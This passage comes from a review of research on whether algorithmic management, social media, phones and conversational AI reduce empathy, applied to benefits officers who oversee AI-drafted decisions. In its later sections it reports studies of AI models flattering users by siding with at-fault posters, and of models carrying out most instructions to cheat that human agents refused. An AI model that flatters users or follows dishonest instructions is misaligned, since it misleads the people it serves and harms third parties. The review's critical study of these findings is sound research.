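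Players whose human managers had seen the AI's recommendation reacted much like those with ordinary human managers. This seems to conflict with Granulo's finding that the harm persists when a human manager uses an algorithm. But the Minecraft players saw only a label saying their manager was human, whereas Granulo's participants read that the manager was using an algorithm. The experiments measured different things, but their results may differ because people respond to what they believe about a decision. If so, claimants may react differently to the same refusal depending on whether the letter mentions the system.

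### Objectification without algorithms

Offices could be impersonal long before they were automated. In *Human “Resources”?*, Belmi and Schroeder (2020) ran seven studies without algorithms, with 2,712 participants in total, and found that people objectify one another more at work than elsewhere.

In one study, researchers texted 154 full-time workers twice a day for a week. Workers who were with someone when the text arrived reported whether they were talking to that person only because they needed something, wanted to be close to the person, and were interested in the person's thoughts and feelings. Across 874 interactions, objectification was about 1.4 points higher at work than outside work on a six-point scale. Some of this difference must reflect who people were with, since they spend much of their free time with family and friends.

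An experiment with photographs avoided that problem. The researchers showed 203 people the same individuals against either a work background, such as an office, or a non-work background, such as a park. Participants then rated statements such as "This person could be a tool to get things done." Average agreement was 4.82 out of 7 for the work backgrounds and 4.46 for the others. The difference is real but fairly small, so a work setting alone probably doesn't explain most of the gap in the texting study.

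Belmi and Schroeder think the cause is calculative thinking, which means weighing what you stand to gain or lose by dealing with someone. When they nudged people to think this way less, those people objectified others less in work settings. Performance scores may well encourage calculative thinking, which would fit Granulo's explanation. But monthly targets on paper could encourage it too, so an officer who sees claimants as units to process may have done so before the AI arrived. The slogan experiment controlled for this, because both groups were at work and differed only in whether a person or an algorithm managed them.

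Algorithmic management may also affect how other people see the workers. In five preregistered studies, Jago, Raveendhran and colleagues (2024) found that people think being managed by an algorithm lowers a worker's status, because they assume the job must be simple. Belmi and Schroeder cite earlier research suggesting that people are more likely to objectify those of lower status. A manager might therefore take less interest in a courier who follows an app than in one who reports to a supervisor, but this is an inference from two separate findings.

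### Managers who use algorithmic ratings

A manager deciding whether to use an algorithm's rating of an employee is doing almost the same job as an officer with a drafted letter. UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes an experiment in which Fangbin Lin, Mandy Cheng and Kerry Humphreys asked 242 experienced managers to evaluate a hypothetical employee. The managers could use an algorithm that scored the employee's relationships with customers. About 60% used the algorithm when it recommended a high rating, but only about 42% did when it recommended a low one. Their reluctance was associated with worry about damaging their relationship with the employee.

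So these managers still thought about the employee when an algorithm was available. It is less clear whether they cared about the employee's welfare, since a manager may just dread an awkward conversation. A benefits officer who only approves letters has no relationship with the claimant to protect, and might be more willing to accept a harsh recommendation.

Lin, Cheng and Humphreys regard the reluctance as a bias, and found a way to remove it. When managers could change how much weight the algorithm gave to different kinds of customer feedback, 63% used it despite the low rating, apparently because they felt they understood how it worked. Letting them adjust only the final score made no difference. The change is good for employees if it makes ratings more accurate, but it might also make managers more comfortable giving someone a bad rating without asking what kind of year that person had.

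The Minecraft experiment had real managers too, about 50 in each condition that used them. Those who saw the AI's recommendations moved partway towards them and gave fewer top ratings, though the resulting drop in pay narrowly missed statistical significance. It isn't obvious that their judgement got worse, because they rated 31% of players as advanced, the same share as had rated themselves that way.

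In the OECD survey, 60% of managers said the tools had improved their decisions, and 32% said they now had more need of social skills such as empathy and active listening. This reflects the demands of the job and doesn't show whether managers' own empathy has changed. Nearly two thirds reported at least one problem, and 27% said the tools did not adequately protect workers' physical and mental health. But the questionnaire listed these problems for them, so their answers don't measure moral attention.

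A poll of 1,000 American managers who use AI at work is less reassuring. HR Dive reports that 43% at least occasionally let AI make layoff decisions unsupervised, and 17% did so often or all the time. Among managers confident in the AI's layoff decisions, 80% at least occasionally left it unsupervised. In the same poll, 91% said they would override a layoff recommendation they disagreed with, but managers have to look at a recommendation before they can disagree with it.

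Other managers protect people from the software. Welcman and Zalmanson (2025), in *The Shock Absorbers of Algorithmic Management*, studied a public transport service where managers and operators shielded drivers from the system's pressure and dealt with conflicts over the allocation and pace of work, among other things. This is a single case, but it suggests that a harsh system can give managers more reason to look after people.

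Managers may also find it harder to hand responsibility to a machine than the idea of a moral buffer suggests. *Me and the Other. Why we can’t blame the algorithm?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, argues that managers can't assign responsibility to AI in the way they do to people. A manager might assume that recruitment specialists had good grounds for choosing certain data, and so share the responsibility with them. If an algorithm suggests the same data, the manager has nobody to share the responsibility with. That might keep some managers careful, but it would have little effect on those who never check what the system recommends.

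Dirk Lindebaum and colleagues are more concerned about the long run. Their 2026 article in the *Academy of Management Review*, which the University of Bath summarises, is about the practical wisdom that managers acquire through experience, reflection and dealing with people. They expect managers under intense time pressure to use generative AI as a shortcut, stop asking questions and gradually lose abilities that include moral insight. They call this "epistemic de-skilling", and their argument closely resembles Vallor's about soldiers and nurses. They also describe the opposite, "epistemic up-skilling", in which managers use AI to challenge their own assumptions. When the AI can't properly explain an answer, managers have to think it through themselves. Lindebaum and colleagues think up-skilling is most likely when managers know they will have to justify their decisions.

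The article presents a theoretical model and contains no measurements of managers. Its account of de-skilling seems plausible, since time pressure is common and shortcuts are tempting. Its account of up-skilling may be too hopeful, because it depends on managers noticing that an explanation is inadequate, and current AI systems can usually produce a fluent explanation for whatever they recommend. If the model is right, the same software could weaken managers' judgement at a firm that counts how many appraisals they finish, and improve it at a firm that makes them explain every low rating to the employee.

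## Do social media and constant phone access reduce empathy?

People worried about technology's effect on empathy before AI assistants existed, and for most of the past 20 years the worry has been about phones and social media. Researchers studying this question have decades of scores on one questionnaire, and they have surveyed the same people a year apart. Nobody has such data for overseers. But these researchers mostly study students and teenagers, so their findings apply to overseers only by inference.

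### Did a generation lose empathy?

Much of the worry goes back to *Changes in dispositional empathy in American college students over time* (Konrath, O'Brien and Hsing, 2011). They combined 72 samples of American students, totaling 13,737 people, who had completed the Interpersonal Reactivity Index between 1979 and 2009. Empathic concern fell most, followed by perspective taking. The other two subscales, fantasy and personal distress, did not change significantly. A University of Michigan press release, *Empathy*, quoted the finding that students were "about 40 percent lower in empathy" than their counterparts of 20 or 30 years earlier, and that figure was reported around the world.

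The scores themselves fell by 10% or less, as Language Log's *Psycho kids today* worked out from the paper's own equations.

| Subscale | Average in 1979 | Average in 2009 | Change | Rank of the average 2009 student among 100 students from 1979 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empathic concern | 4.06 | 3.64 | −10% | About 26th from the bottom |
| Perspective taking | 3.66 | 3.36 | −8% | About 33rd from the bottom |

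The percentile ranks assume that scores follow a bell curve with the average spread the paper gives. They probably explain the headline, because a drop from the 50th percentile to the 26th is a 48% fall in rank and a drop to the 33rd is a 34% fall, which averages out at about 40%. The change was large compared with the differences between students, but the typical student of 2009 gave only slightly less caring answers than the typical student of 1979.

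The student samples may also be unrepresentative, because psychologists often survey whichever undergraduates are taking an introductory course. Pooling many such samples doesn't fix this. If psychology courses attracted a different kind of student in 2009 than in 1979, the average empathy score could have fallen without anyone becoming less empathic.

Konrath and O'Brien suggested media as one possible cause. Konrath told Live Science (*Today's College Students Lack Empathy*) that Americans were taking in three times as much information outside work as they had 30 years earlier, and that these students had grown up with video games. O'Brien also suggested that people who get used to tuning out their online friends' problems might start doing so offline, which is the carry-over claim from the four-claim chain applied to Facebook.

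Then the scores went back up. Konrath and other researchers extended the analysis to 2018 in *Empathy trends in American youth between 1979 and 2018* and found that both perspective taking and empathic concern had risen since 2009. Two nationally representative surveys, each measuring one of these traits, also showed a rise, so it is harder to attribute the change to which students took psychology. In *The Kids Are Alright*, presented at a 2022 conference, Konrath, Davis and colleagues dated the turning point to 2008 and the recession that followed.

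Empathy scores fell before most students had a smartphone, then rose as smartphones spread. Apple launched the iPhone in 2007. According to the Pew Research Center, about 35% of American adults owned a smartphone in 2011 and 77% did by early 2018. If phones simply wore empathy down, scores should have fallen fastest in those years.

Phones could still have done some harm if something else was raising empathy scores faster than phones were lowering them. The update tested several explanations and found some evidence that changes in how people relate to one another contributed to the rise. Economic conditions were not a major factor, according to NonProfit PRO. Describing oneself as caring may also have become more fashionable, which a questionnaire can't distinguish from caring more.

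The recovery may not cover every kind of empathy either. In *Is Trait Empathy Still Declining in American College Students?*, Vitaglione and Van Allen (2024) found that the decline had reversed on a measure of affective empathy but continued on a measure of cognitive empathy. Their sample was only 178 students, so this is a weak reason to doubt the much larger update.

### Are heavier users less empathic?

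National averages can't show whether the people who use social media most are the ones who change. For *Do social media foster or curtail adolescents' empathy?*, Vossen and Valkenburg surveyed 942 Dutch adolescents aged 10 to 14 twice, a year apart. Those who used social media more increased in both cognitive and affective empathy over the year.

Surveying pupils twice is clearly better than surveying them once, because those who were already empathic at the start don't count as having gained. But a 12-year-old who is making lots of new friends will probably message more and also get better at understanding people, and the messaging may not be the cause. The study also relied on pupils' ratings of their own empathy. Vossen and Valkenburg acknowledged that theirs was the first longitudinal study of the question and needed replication, according to Pacific Standard's *Can Facebook Foster Adolescents'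 Empathy?*

Later reviews mostly found an association in the same direction. Researchers at Georgia State University pooled 13 studies of more than 10,000 adolescents, averaging about 16 years old, and found a small positive association between social media use and overall empathy, according to shortnewsweb's *Experts challenge idea that social media harms teen empathy* (2026). *Adolescent Social Media Use and Emotional Intelligence* (Piccerillo and Digennaro, 2024) reviewed 25 studies and also concluded that use went with higher empathy. All 25 relied on questionnaires, and only four followed people over time.

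Results differ for adults. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Alison Jane Martingano describes a survey of more than 1,250 Americans. People who said they checked Facebook, Instagram and Twitter more often scored lower on every measure of empathy except personal distress, which was higher. *Empathy, Narcissism, Alexithymia, and Social Media Use*, by Martingano and her co-authors, combines these results with earlier studies. It reports a positive association between social media use and empathy in Europe and among under-18s, but no meaningful association in the United States as a whole or among adults. Newer data also tended to show a more positive association.

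Martingano suggests that Americans use social media in a more self-centred way, posting more about their achievements. That could be right, but the pooled studies also differ in their samples, questions and dates, and there are too few of them to separate these explanations. Among adults, the group that includes overseers, the pooled association is close to zero.

Some of these studies find different results for cognitive and affective empathy. In a study of 503 Spanish adolescents, included in Piccerillo and Digennaro's review, Errasti and colleagues found that those who used Facebook more often scored higher on both. More frequent Twitter use was significantly associated only with affective empathy. One explanation is that people mostly used Facebook to keep up with people they knew, while Twitter often showed them strangers' anger, which they could share without understanding any particular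 person.

How people use social media seems to matter more than how often. *Social Media Engagement and Usage Patterns, Mental Health Comorbidities, and Empathic Measures* (2025) found that Italian adolescents with signs of addiction-like use scored about 0.42 standard deviations lower on perspective taking than ordinary users. The average member of this group would score higher than about 34 of 100 ordinary users. A second addiction scale showed no significant difference at its usual cut-off of 24. A difference of about 0.45 standard deviations appeared only after the researchers lowered the cut-off to 17, which gave them another chance to find a difference by luck. Teenagers who find other people hard to read may retreat to their phones, so phone use may not have caused the difference.

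All of these associations are small enough to doubt. In 2026, Teague and colleagues pooled 153 longitudinal studies of children and digital media, with about 360,000 participants, and linked social media to depression and other problems. Ferguson (2026), in *Screen Time and How Weak Meta-Studies Misinform Us*, objects that almost all of Teague's correlations are below 0.10 and likely to be statistical noise. If Ferguson is right to ignore harms that small, it would be inconsistent to count an equally small gain in empathy as a benefit.

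Teague's team also looked for benefits, and found no link between social media and better relationships with peers. *Massive analysis of longitudinal data links social media to poorer youth mental health* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Teague as saying that empathy has not been "rigorously studied in this way at all". That is slightly unfair to the Dutch study, but one survey with a single follow-up is little research.

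### Turkle's argument about conversation

Sherry Turkle, a sociologist and psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has made the most influential case that phones reduce empathy. Her argument in *Reclaiming Conversation* (2015) goes roughly like this:

1. People learn empathy mainly by talking face to face, where they see what their words do to someone.
2. Good conversation includes dull and awkward stretches, and people have to sit through them to reach anything that matters.
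3. A phone offers a way out of those stretches, so people take it.
4. Even a silent phone keeps talk shallow, because nobody wants to start on something painful if a message may interrupt it.
5. People therefore get less practice at empathy, and children may never properly acquire it.

A student told Turkle that it takes about seven minutes to find out whether a conversation will go anywhere. Turkle thinks people need time alone with their own thoughts before they can listen properly to anyone else, and that phones fill that time too. As a fairly mild remedy, she wants families, schools and offices to keep some times and places, such as the dinner table, free of devices.

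This argument has the same structure as Vallor's argument about soldiers and nurses, but here the practice that technology takes away is conversation. It also has the same weakness, because its conclusion holds only if people don't get that practice in some other way.

Some evidence contradicts Turkle's account of displacement. Brown (2024) reports in *Social Media Don't Displace In-Person Hangouts for Teens* that teenagers who use social media heavily also spend the most time with friends in person. Hales followed 653 teenagers for three years in *Social Media and Teen Self-Esteem* and found that early use was not associated with less time with friends.

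But sociable teenagers probably do more of everything that involves friends, which would hide some displacement. Taking the technology away from randomly chosen people is a better test. Allcott and colleagues did this in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020) by paying Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. This freed about an hour a day, and the users spent some of it with family and friends and some of it watching television alone. So social media seems to displace some time with other people, though clearly not hour for hour.

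The other reply to Turkle is that online contact also exercises empathy. A girl whose friend texts "i'm fine" has to work out whether he is, and she has longer to think about her answer than she would in person. The Dutch results fit this reply, as do the positive results for under-18s in Martingano's pooled studies. Turkle could answer that the girl learns less from a text than from her friend's face, and that she can put the phone down when his reply is hard to deal with. Both arguments seem right, but the surveys don't record what people were doing online, so they can't show which matters more.

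Turkle's fourth step, about the silent phone, is the easiest to test in a laboratory.

### Adding and removing phones

*Can you connect with me now?* (Przybylski and Weinstein, 2013) reports a widely cited experiment in which pairs of strangers talked for ten minutes with either a mobile phone or a notebook nearby. Nobody used the phone. Some pairs talked about plastic Christmas trees, and others about the most important events of their past year. The phone made no clear difference to the conversations about trees. In the more personal conversations, people with a phone nearby trusted their partner less and felt that the partner showed less empathy.

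Misra and colleagues reported something similar in *The iPhone Effect*, an observational study of 100 pairs of people talking in coffee shops. People rated their partner's empathic concern lower when either of them had a phone out. But here the participants chose whether to put a phone on the table, and someone bored by a conversation is more likely to do so.

Crowley and colleagues (2018) and Linares and Sellier (2021) repeated the laboratory experiment, and neither team found that the mere presence of a phone made people feel less close or less understood. The original experiments had only about 70 people each, split between several conditions, so a chance result was fairly likely. The effect may exist in some circumstances, but it now looks like poor support for Turkle's fourth step.

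Dwyer, Kushlev and Dunn (2018), in *Smartphones undermine enjoyment of face-to-face social interactions*, studied the effect of phones that people could use. They had about 300 people eat with friends or family at a café, and randomly assigned them to keep their phones on the table or put them away. Those with phones on the table felt more distracted and enjoyed the meal slightly less. This fits a 2019 proposal by David Sbarra and colleagues, quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Technology in Context*, that smartphones trigger people's need to confide and respond, but direct it to a broad network of absent people at the expense of whoever is present.

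The café experiment found a momentary effect on diners' enjoyment, but nobody tested whether they were less attentive to people the next day. Being distracted around a friend doesn't necessarily mean that someone has become less empathic.

Uhls and colleagues (2014) tested a longer break from screens in *Five days at outdoor education camp without screens improves preteen skills with nonverbal emotion cues*. Fifty-one children from a school in California spent five days at a nature camp without phones, computers or television, while another 54 from the same school stayed at home and carried on as usual. Both groups tried to identify emotions in photographs of faces and short filmed scenes before and after the five days.

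On the photographs, the campers' average fell from 14.02 mistakes to 9.41, and the others' fell from 12.24 to 9.81. The campers improved almost twice as much, but they started out worse, and the two groups finished only 0.4 mistakes apart. Luck on the first test may explain part of the campers' improvement, as it may for the drop among the Polish doctors whose detection rates fell most.

Even if the whole gain is real, the lack of screens may not have caused it. The campers also spent five days with their classmates from breakfast until bedtime, which gave them a lot of practice at reading faces. Turkle, who cites the study, might reply that children talk to one another when they don't have phones. Comparing them with children at a camp that allowed phones would have helped test this. Recognising a sad face is also a part of cognitive empathy that doesn't show whether a child would go over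 to ask what is wrong.

If phones did hold these children back, five days was enough to undo much of the effect, which would suggest a habit more than a lasting loss. Map users showed a similar pattern, learning a neighbourhood normally when they followed a person through it.

### Does seeing more suffering make people care less?

Social media also shows people far more distress than they would otherwise see, sometimes a bombing, a lost dog and a stranger's cancer diagnosis within a minute. The worry is that people will become desensitised to pictures of war, as they might to claim files after reading a long run of them.

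Most experiments on media and empathy have used violent entertainment. In *Comfortably Numb* (Bushman and Anderson, 2009), 320 students played a violent or a non-violent video game for 20 minutes, then overheard what sounded like a fight outside the room that left someone injured. Those who had played the violent game were slightly less likely to say they had heard the fight, and rated it as less serious. Among the students who went to help, those who had played the violent game took 73 seconds on average, compared with 16 seconds for the others.

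Hearing the fight at all is very close to moral attention, and experiments rarely measure it. But the two groups were about equally likely to help, at 21% and 25%, so the difference in speed comes from the minority who left the room to help. The students had also just stopped playing, so the effect could be brief, left over from being wound up by the game or absorbed in it.

Longer studies are less worrying. Kühn and colleagues (2018), in *The Myth of Blunted Gamers*, randomly assigned adults who didn't normally play video games to play a violent game, a peaceful one or nothing for eight weeks. Brain scans showed no sign that the violent game had dulled players' responses to pictures of people in pain. Vossen and Fikkers (2021), in *The mediating role of sympathy*, surveyed 878 young Dutch adolescents three times to test whether violent media affected how they treated others by reducing their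 empathy or sympathy. They found no significant link through either empathy or sympathy.

Players know that nobody in a game gets hurt, so these results may not apply to real footage. Someone scrolling past a real bombing usually can't do anything about it, and may learn to look away because looking is painful and useless. That habit would be sensible on a phone but bad for a benefits officer, who can help the people whose cases they handle.

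Social media may intensify outrage rather than dull it. Brady and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, analysed 12.7 million tweets and found that users who got more likes and shares for expressing outrage later expressed more of it. According to an article from Hobart and William Smith Colleges on myths about screens, technology can also amplify compassion in "unexpected, sometimes counterproductive ways". For example, a teenager might stay up all night messaging a friend in crisis and be too tired to help anyone the next day.

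People who post angrily every evening still respond to wrongdoing, but they may have got used to responding when a crowd has already pointed it out. An overseer has no crowd to point out a discharge note on the fourth page of the attachments. Counting tweets can't show whether the habit affects what people notice by themselves.

Repeated exposure to such posts is more likely to affect people who can't scroll past them, such as the content moderators who remove them. Some moderators report distress or numbness.

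### What applies to AI assistance

Social media connects people to other people. A teenager reading a friend's post sees the friend's own words, often with a photograph, and the friend can reply if she misunderstands him. An AI assistant can act as an intermediary between the officer and the claimant, or make contact with the claimant seem unnecessary. If social media does build empathy in Dutch 12-year-olds, it presumably does so through those replies, so the result gives little reassurance about a tool that removes them.

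*Emotional Embodiment in the Digital Age* (2026), a conceptual paper, attributes empathic understanding in face-to-face meetings to gestures, facial expressions and tone of voice. An officer working from paper files never had most of these cues, so an AI assistant can take away only the claimant's own letter and perhaps a phone call.

Turkle's argument therefore fits AI assistance better than it fits the phones she wrote about. Calling a claimant to ask why she missed an appointment is awkward, and an officer can easily avoid it by approving the AI's finished draft. The officer then has no contact with the claimant at all, while a boy who texts his grandmother because he can't face a call has still been in touch with her. But this only makes the second and third claims of the chain plausible, because Turkle's evidence that less conversation reduces empathy is not strong even for children.

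The studies of adults give little reason to expect that the officer's own phone and social media habits have already made them less empathic. They also provide little evidence about a tool that someone uses for eight hours a day because their job requires it. People choose how much to use Instagram, and that choice is the main reason the surveys are hard to interpret. If an agency introduced an assistant in one office a year before another, the two offices would provide a fairer comparison than almost any survey of social media users.

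A study of AI assistance should also record how officers use the assistant, as well as for how many hours. Two officers could each spend all day with it, one using it to get through letters without reading them and the other to find the claimants who most need a call. Pooling officers like these could easily produce a correlation near zero between hours of use and empathy. Phone records would help to distinguish the two kinds of use, and an agency with old records could check whether officers called claimants less often after AI drafts were introduced.

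## Does using conversational AI change how people treat others?

Unlike social media, which puts people in touch with one another, a chatbot can comfort someone, advise them or act for them without involving anyone else. Psychologists have begun to test whether this changes how people treat the humans they deal with next. Most of their studies randomly assigned people to different experiences with AI, which avoids the main weakness of the social media surveys. But the participants were mostly members of the public, not overseers, and researchers nearly always measured the result in the same session, too soon to detect a lasting loss.

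### Believing that AI can empathise

Empathy offloading, or leaving the empathising to AI, starts with the belief that an AI system can do the caring. Shastry and Gray (2026) report four studies of offloading in *Go Cry to Gpt*. In the first, people who thought AI was more capable of empathy were also more willing to offload. In the second, changing how capable of empathy AI seemed changed people's willingness to offload.

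In the other two studies, described in the preprint *Go Cry to GPT*, participants became less willing to empathise with someone after learning that a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, had already given that person emotional support. In one study they made less effort to take the person's perspective, and in the other they offered fewer empathic responses. Across the behavioural tasks, people asked fewer empathic questions and spent less time comforting others.

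It isn't obvious that these participants did anything wrong. Most people would probably spend less time comforting a friend whose sister had just sat with him for an hour. If so, the participants made a fairly reasonable guess about how much comfort the person still needed. But they may have underestimated it. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, cite earlier research in which people felt less heard once they learned that an empathic message came from AI.

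The most worrying result for oversight is that people ask fewer questions. Suppose the benefits agency gives claimants a chatbot to talk to while they wait, and the officer can see that the woman who missed her appointment has used it. The officer may assume that the chatbot has already asked how she is, and so not call her. The chatbot may well have made her feel better, but the officer still needs to know about the hospital stay, which a call would have revealed.

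### AI that seems to have feelings

A machine that seems emotional may also change how people see one another. Dolan (2025), in *Assimilation-induced dehumanization*, describes five experiments in which Hye-young Kim and Ann McGill tested this. Kim and McGill suggest that people group an emotionally capable AI with humans. Since people still think AI has less of a mind than a person, including it lowers their view of the group, and humans start to seem a little more like machines.

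| Participants | What they saw or read about | Effect of the more emotional AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 195 | A humanoid robot dancing or doing parkour | More support for harsh treatment of employees, such as replacing hot meals with shakes |
| 451 | The same robot, with abilities described as moderate or superhuman | People seemed less human if its abilities were moderate, but more human if they were superhuman |
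| 651 | An AI therapist, an AI for medical diagnosis or survey software | People seemed less human, but only after reading about the therapist |
| 280 | An article on AI's remarkable emotional abilities or its emotional limits | People seemed less human, and more participants chose an Amazon gift card after reading about poor working conditions there |
| 331 | A customer service assistant with or without emotional skills | Human operators seemed less human, and fewer participants gave their 25-cent bonus to a fund for the operators' mental health |

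The first result could instead be an effect of mood, because a dancing robot is more fun to watch than one doing parkour, and people in a good mood might be less concerned about other people's lunches. The later experiments used written descriptions, which makes this explanation less likely. Dolan gives the direction of the effects but not their size, and the choices involved small sums, so it is hard to tell how much these views of other people would affect a decision about someone's income.

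Participants mostly watched or read about these systems rather than using them, so the results concern beliefs about AI more than its use. The third experiment is fairly reassuring about the benefits office, because a system that reads and summarises files resembles the diagnosis program, which had no more effect than the survey software. But a system that also writes warm, sympathetic letters is closer to the therapist.

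The reversal in the second experiment makes it harder to predict how more capable AI will affect the way people treat others. The superhuman robot supposedly had infrared and X-ray vision, which made it clearly different from people. Today's AI systems are much better than most people at many mental tasks, but they chat like people, so users could plausibly see them as either similar to people or clearly different.

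### Unfair treatment by AI

In *AI-induced indifference*, Raina Zhang and colleagues studied people who had just had a bad experience with AI. In the first of two games, either an AI or a human gave participants an unfair share of money or tasks. In the second, participants could give up some of their own reward to punish a different player, always a human, who had acted selfishly. The researchers call this prosocial punishment because the punisher makes a sacrifice to uphold a standard of fairness.

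| Experiment | Participants | Punished after an unfair AI | Punished after an unfair human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 499 | 12% | 19% |
| 2a | 401 | 78% | 88% |
| 2b | 521 | 74% | 84% |
| 3 | 1,004 | 64% | 77% |

From experiment 2a onwards, the choice also affected a third player who had behaved fairly, which may be why so many more people punished. Experiment 2a took place a year before the release of ChatGPT and 2b a year after it, and the gap was about ten percentage points both times, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on AI being unfamiliar. In experiment 3, the first game was about time and the second about money, which suggests the effect can carry over from one kind of decision to another.

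*AI-induced indifference* attributes the effect to blame. People blamed the AI less than they blamed a human for the same unfair treatment, so they had less desire to punish injustice, and that weaker desire carried over to the next unfair person they met.

But "indifference" may be the wrong word, because these figures compare an unfair AI with an unfair human. The gap could arise because the human made people angry, without the AI making anyone less caring. The blame explanation fits that reading fairly well. Adding a group that was treated fairly by an AI, or one that skipped the first game, would help separate the two explanations.

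Punishing a selfish player also isn't the same as caring about a victim. Still, overseers sometimes have to make an effort to address an injustice that doesn't affect them. If an algorithmic manager has just unfairly cut an officer's bonus, the officer might be less inclined to challenge a colleague's unfair refusal than if a human manager had cut it. That would result from how the agency treats the officer, not from using AI to summarise files.

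### Advice from a chatbot that flatters

People increasingly ask chatbots about arguments with friends and partners, and chatbots have tended to take their side. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

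The researchers then tested how this flattery affects people. In two experiments, 1,605 people imagined being at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either backed them or told them they were wrong. Those who read the flattering reply rated their willingness to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour 28% lower in one experiment and 21% lower in the other. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with either a flattering chatbot or one that wasn't. Those who used the flattering chatbot rated their willingness to make amends 10% lower, a difference of about half a point on a seven-point scale. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 50% of them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

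One likely reason is that the flattering replies mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to consider that person's point of view. An overseer could have the same problem with an assistant that is too agreeable. Suppose the officer types that the claimant simply didn't turn up and asks whether a refusal is fair. If the assistant just agrees, the officer becomes more confident without having considered the claimant's side.

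Cheng and colleagues also tested whether it mattered that the flatterer was an AI. In one experiment, they gave participants identical replies but told some that a person had written them. Participants trusted the supposed human more, but the flattery had about the same effect on their willingness to make amends. A flattering friend would presumably do the same harm, but most people's friends agree with them less often than the AI did and aren't available at all hours.

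These experiments had no neutral chatbot. They compared people who were told they were right with people who were told they were wrong, so some of the gap may come from disapproval making people more apologetic. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral AI that presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In one study of 1,099 people, those who discussed a conflict once with a flattering AI didn't blame the other person more, or take that person's perspective less, than those who discussed it with the neutral one. These outcomes differ from willingness to apologise, so the studies don't contradict each other, but the result is a reason to doubt that flattery by itself reduces people's efforts to understand others.

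In Stanford University's account of the research, Cheng worries that people will "lose the skills to deal with difficult social situations" (Stanford, 2026). These experiments didn't test for such a lasting loss.

Ibrahim and colleagues came somewhat closer to answering this question with a three-week experiment. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations with it about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone. By the end, people with the flattering AI were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7). The flattering-AI group spent just as much time with others as the neutral group did, and the two groups did not differ in intellectual humility (openness to being wrong).

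Three weeks of flattery seems to have made users slightly less satisfied with other people's company, without making them withdraw from it. The researchers suggest that getting used to being understood without effort might eventually affect how people support others, but they didn't test this or check whether the loss of satisfaction lasted after the conversations stopped.

### Giving instructions to a machine

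People may also ask AI to do things they wouldn't do themselves. The basic test in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) was a game in which participants saw ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying without anyone knowing.

In the first experiment, with 597 people, about 95% of those who reported their own die rolls were honest. Others had to let a machine report for them. When they wrote an explicit rule for each number, such as "if the roll is 2, report 6", about 75% were honest. When they chose example data to train the machine, about 50% were. When they only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% were. A second experiment let people choose whether to delegate, and the results for those who did were very similar.

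The researchers think this happens because most people don't like to see themselves as cheats. They can avoid telling a clear lie, such as writing "report 6", by turning a dial towards profit and leaving the method to the machine.

How much people cheat when they delegate depends much more on how vague the instruction is than on whether a machine receives it. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, they asked for cheating about a quarter of the time, with no clear difference between instructions for a machine and instructions for a human. In a later version about taxes, where cheating took money from the Red Cross, people wanted machines to declare 82.9% of their income and humans to declare 85.0%, a small but real difference. Köbis and colleagues used the dial, which let people set a vague goal, only with machines, so they can't show whether people would be equally dishonest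 if they could give a human assistant the same kind of goal. Some bosses do tell employees to "just hit the target", which suggests that some people would.

Human and AI agents differed much more in how they responded. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money, while the AI models carried out about 60% to 95%. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. Still, replacing a person with a machine can remove someone who would have refused, even if the people giving the instructions are as honest as before.

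In the benefits office, this result applies more to the managers who configure the system than to the officer. A manager who would never tell staff to refuse a woman benefits because she was in hospital might still set a target for savings, and the system might then write "no good reason given" on borderline files. Without the system, some officers would have ignored such a target. Whether an overseer who reviews the drafts feels responsible for them is a separate question.

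### Working on a problem with AI

Most overseers use their AI system to get through their work, rather than to confide in it or ask it to cheat, and there is little evidence about this kind of use. In *From Imagination to Simulation*, Karl reports a study of 22 master's students in creative fields who came up with ideas for dealing with homelessness in Barcelona, some with a chatbot and some without. Afterwards, they completed parts of the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, Davis's empathy questionnaire.

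Students who had used the chatbot scored lower on the fantasy subscale than the others (2.39 compared with 3.00, p = 0.029), though the two groups had started about equal. Perspective taking was also lower after using AI, but not significantly. Karl argues that the students had less need to imagine life on the street because the chatbot did it for them.

The measure doesn't fit that argument very well, because the fantasy items are about fictional characters, not real people. It would also be odd if one task with a chatbot changed how someone answers them. With so few students, a couple of unusual people could account for much of the gap. Karl acknowledges that the sample is small and that only a longer study could show whether the fall lasts.

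When the students talked through their work afterwards, those who had used the chatbot were less likely to use phrases such as "I imagine" and "I feel". They also produced more practical solutions. They may only have picked up the chatbot's way of talking, but this is still the right sort of change to look for in overseers, whose managers would probably notice higher productivity long before they noticed a difference in how the overseers talk.

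### Coaching people to express empathy

Kumar and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that AI can help. They had 968 Americans offer support by text to an AI system playing someone with a problem, such as a job loss or a parent's cancer diagnosis. Everyone had three conversations of about four minutes each. Between conversations, some got personal feedback from an AI coach, some watched two short videos by a human expert, some got both and some got neither.

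The researchers scored six behaviours. Three tend to make people feel heard: encouraging them to say more, acknowledging their feelings and showing that you understand. The other three tend to do the opposite: giving unsolicited advice, talking about yourself and brushing feelings aside. Relative to no training, overall scores rose by 0.55 standard deviations with the videos, 0.98 with the coach and 1.26 with both. Coached participants gave less unsolicited advice and asked more questions, and they rarely copied the coach's wording.

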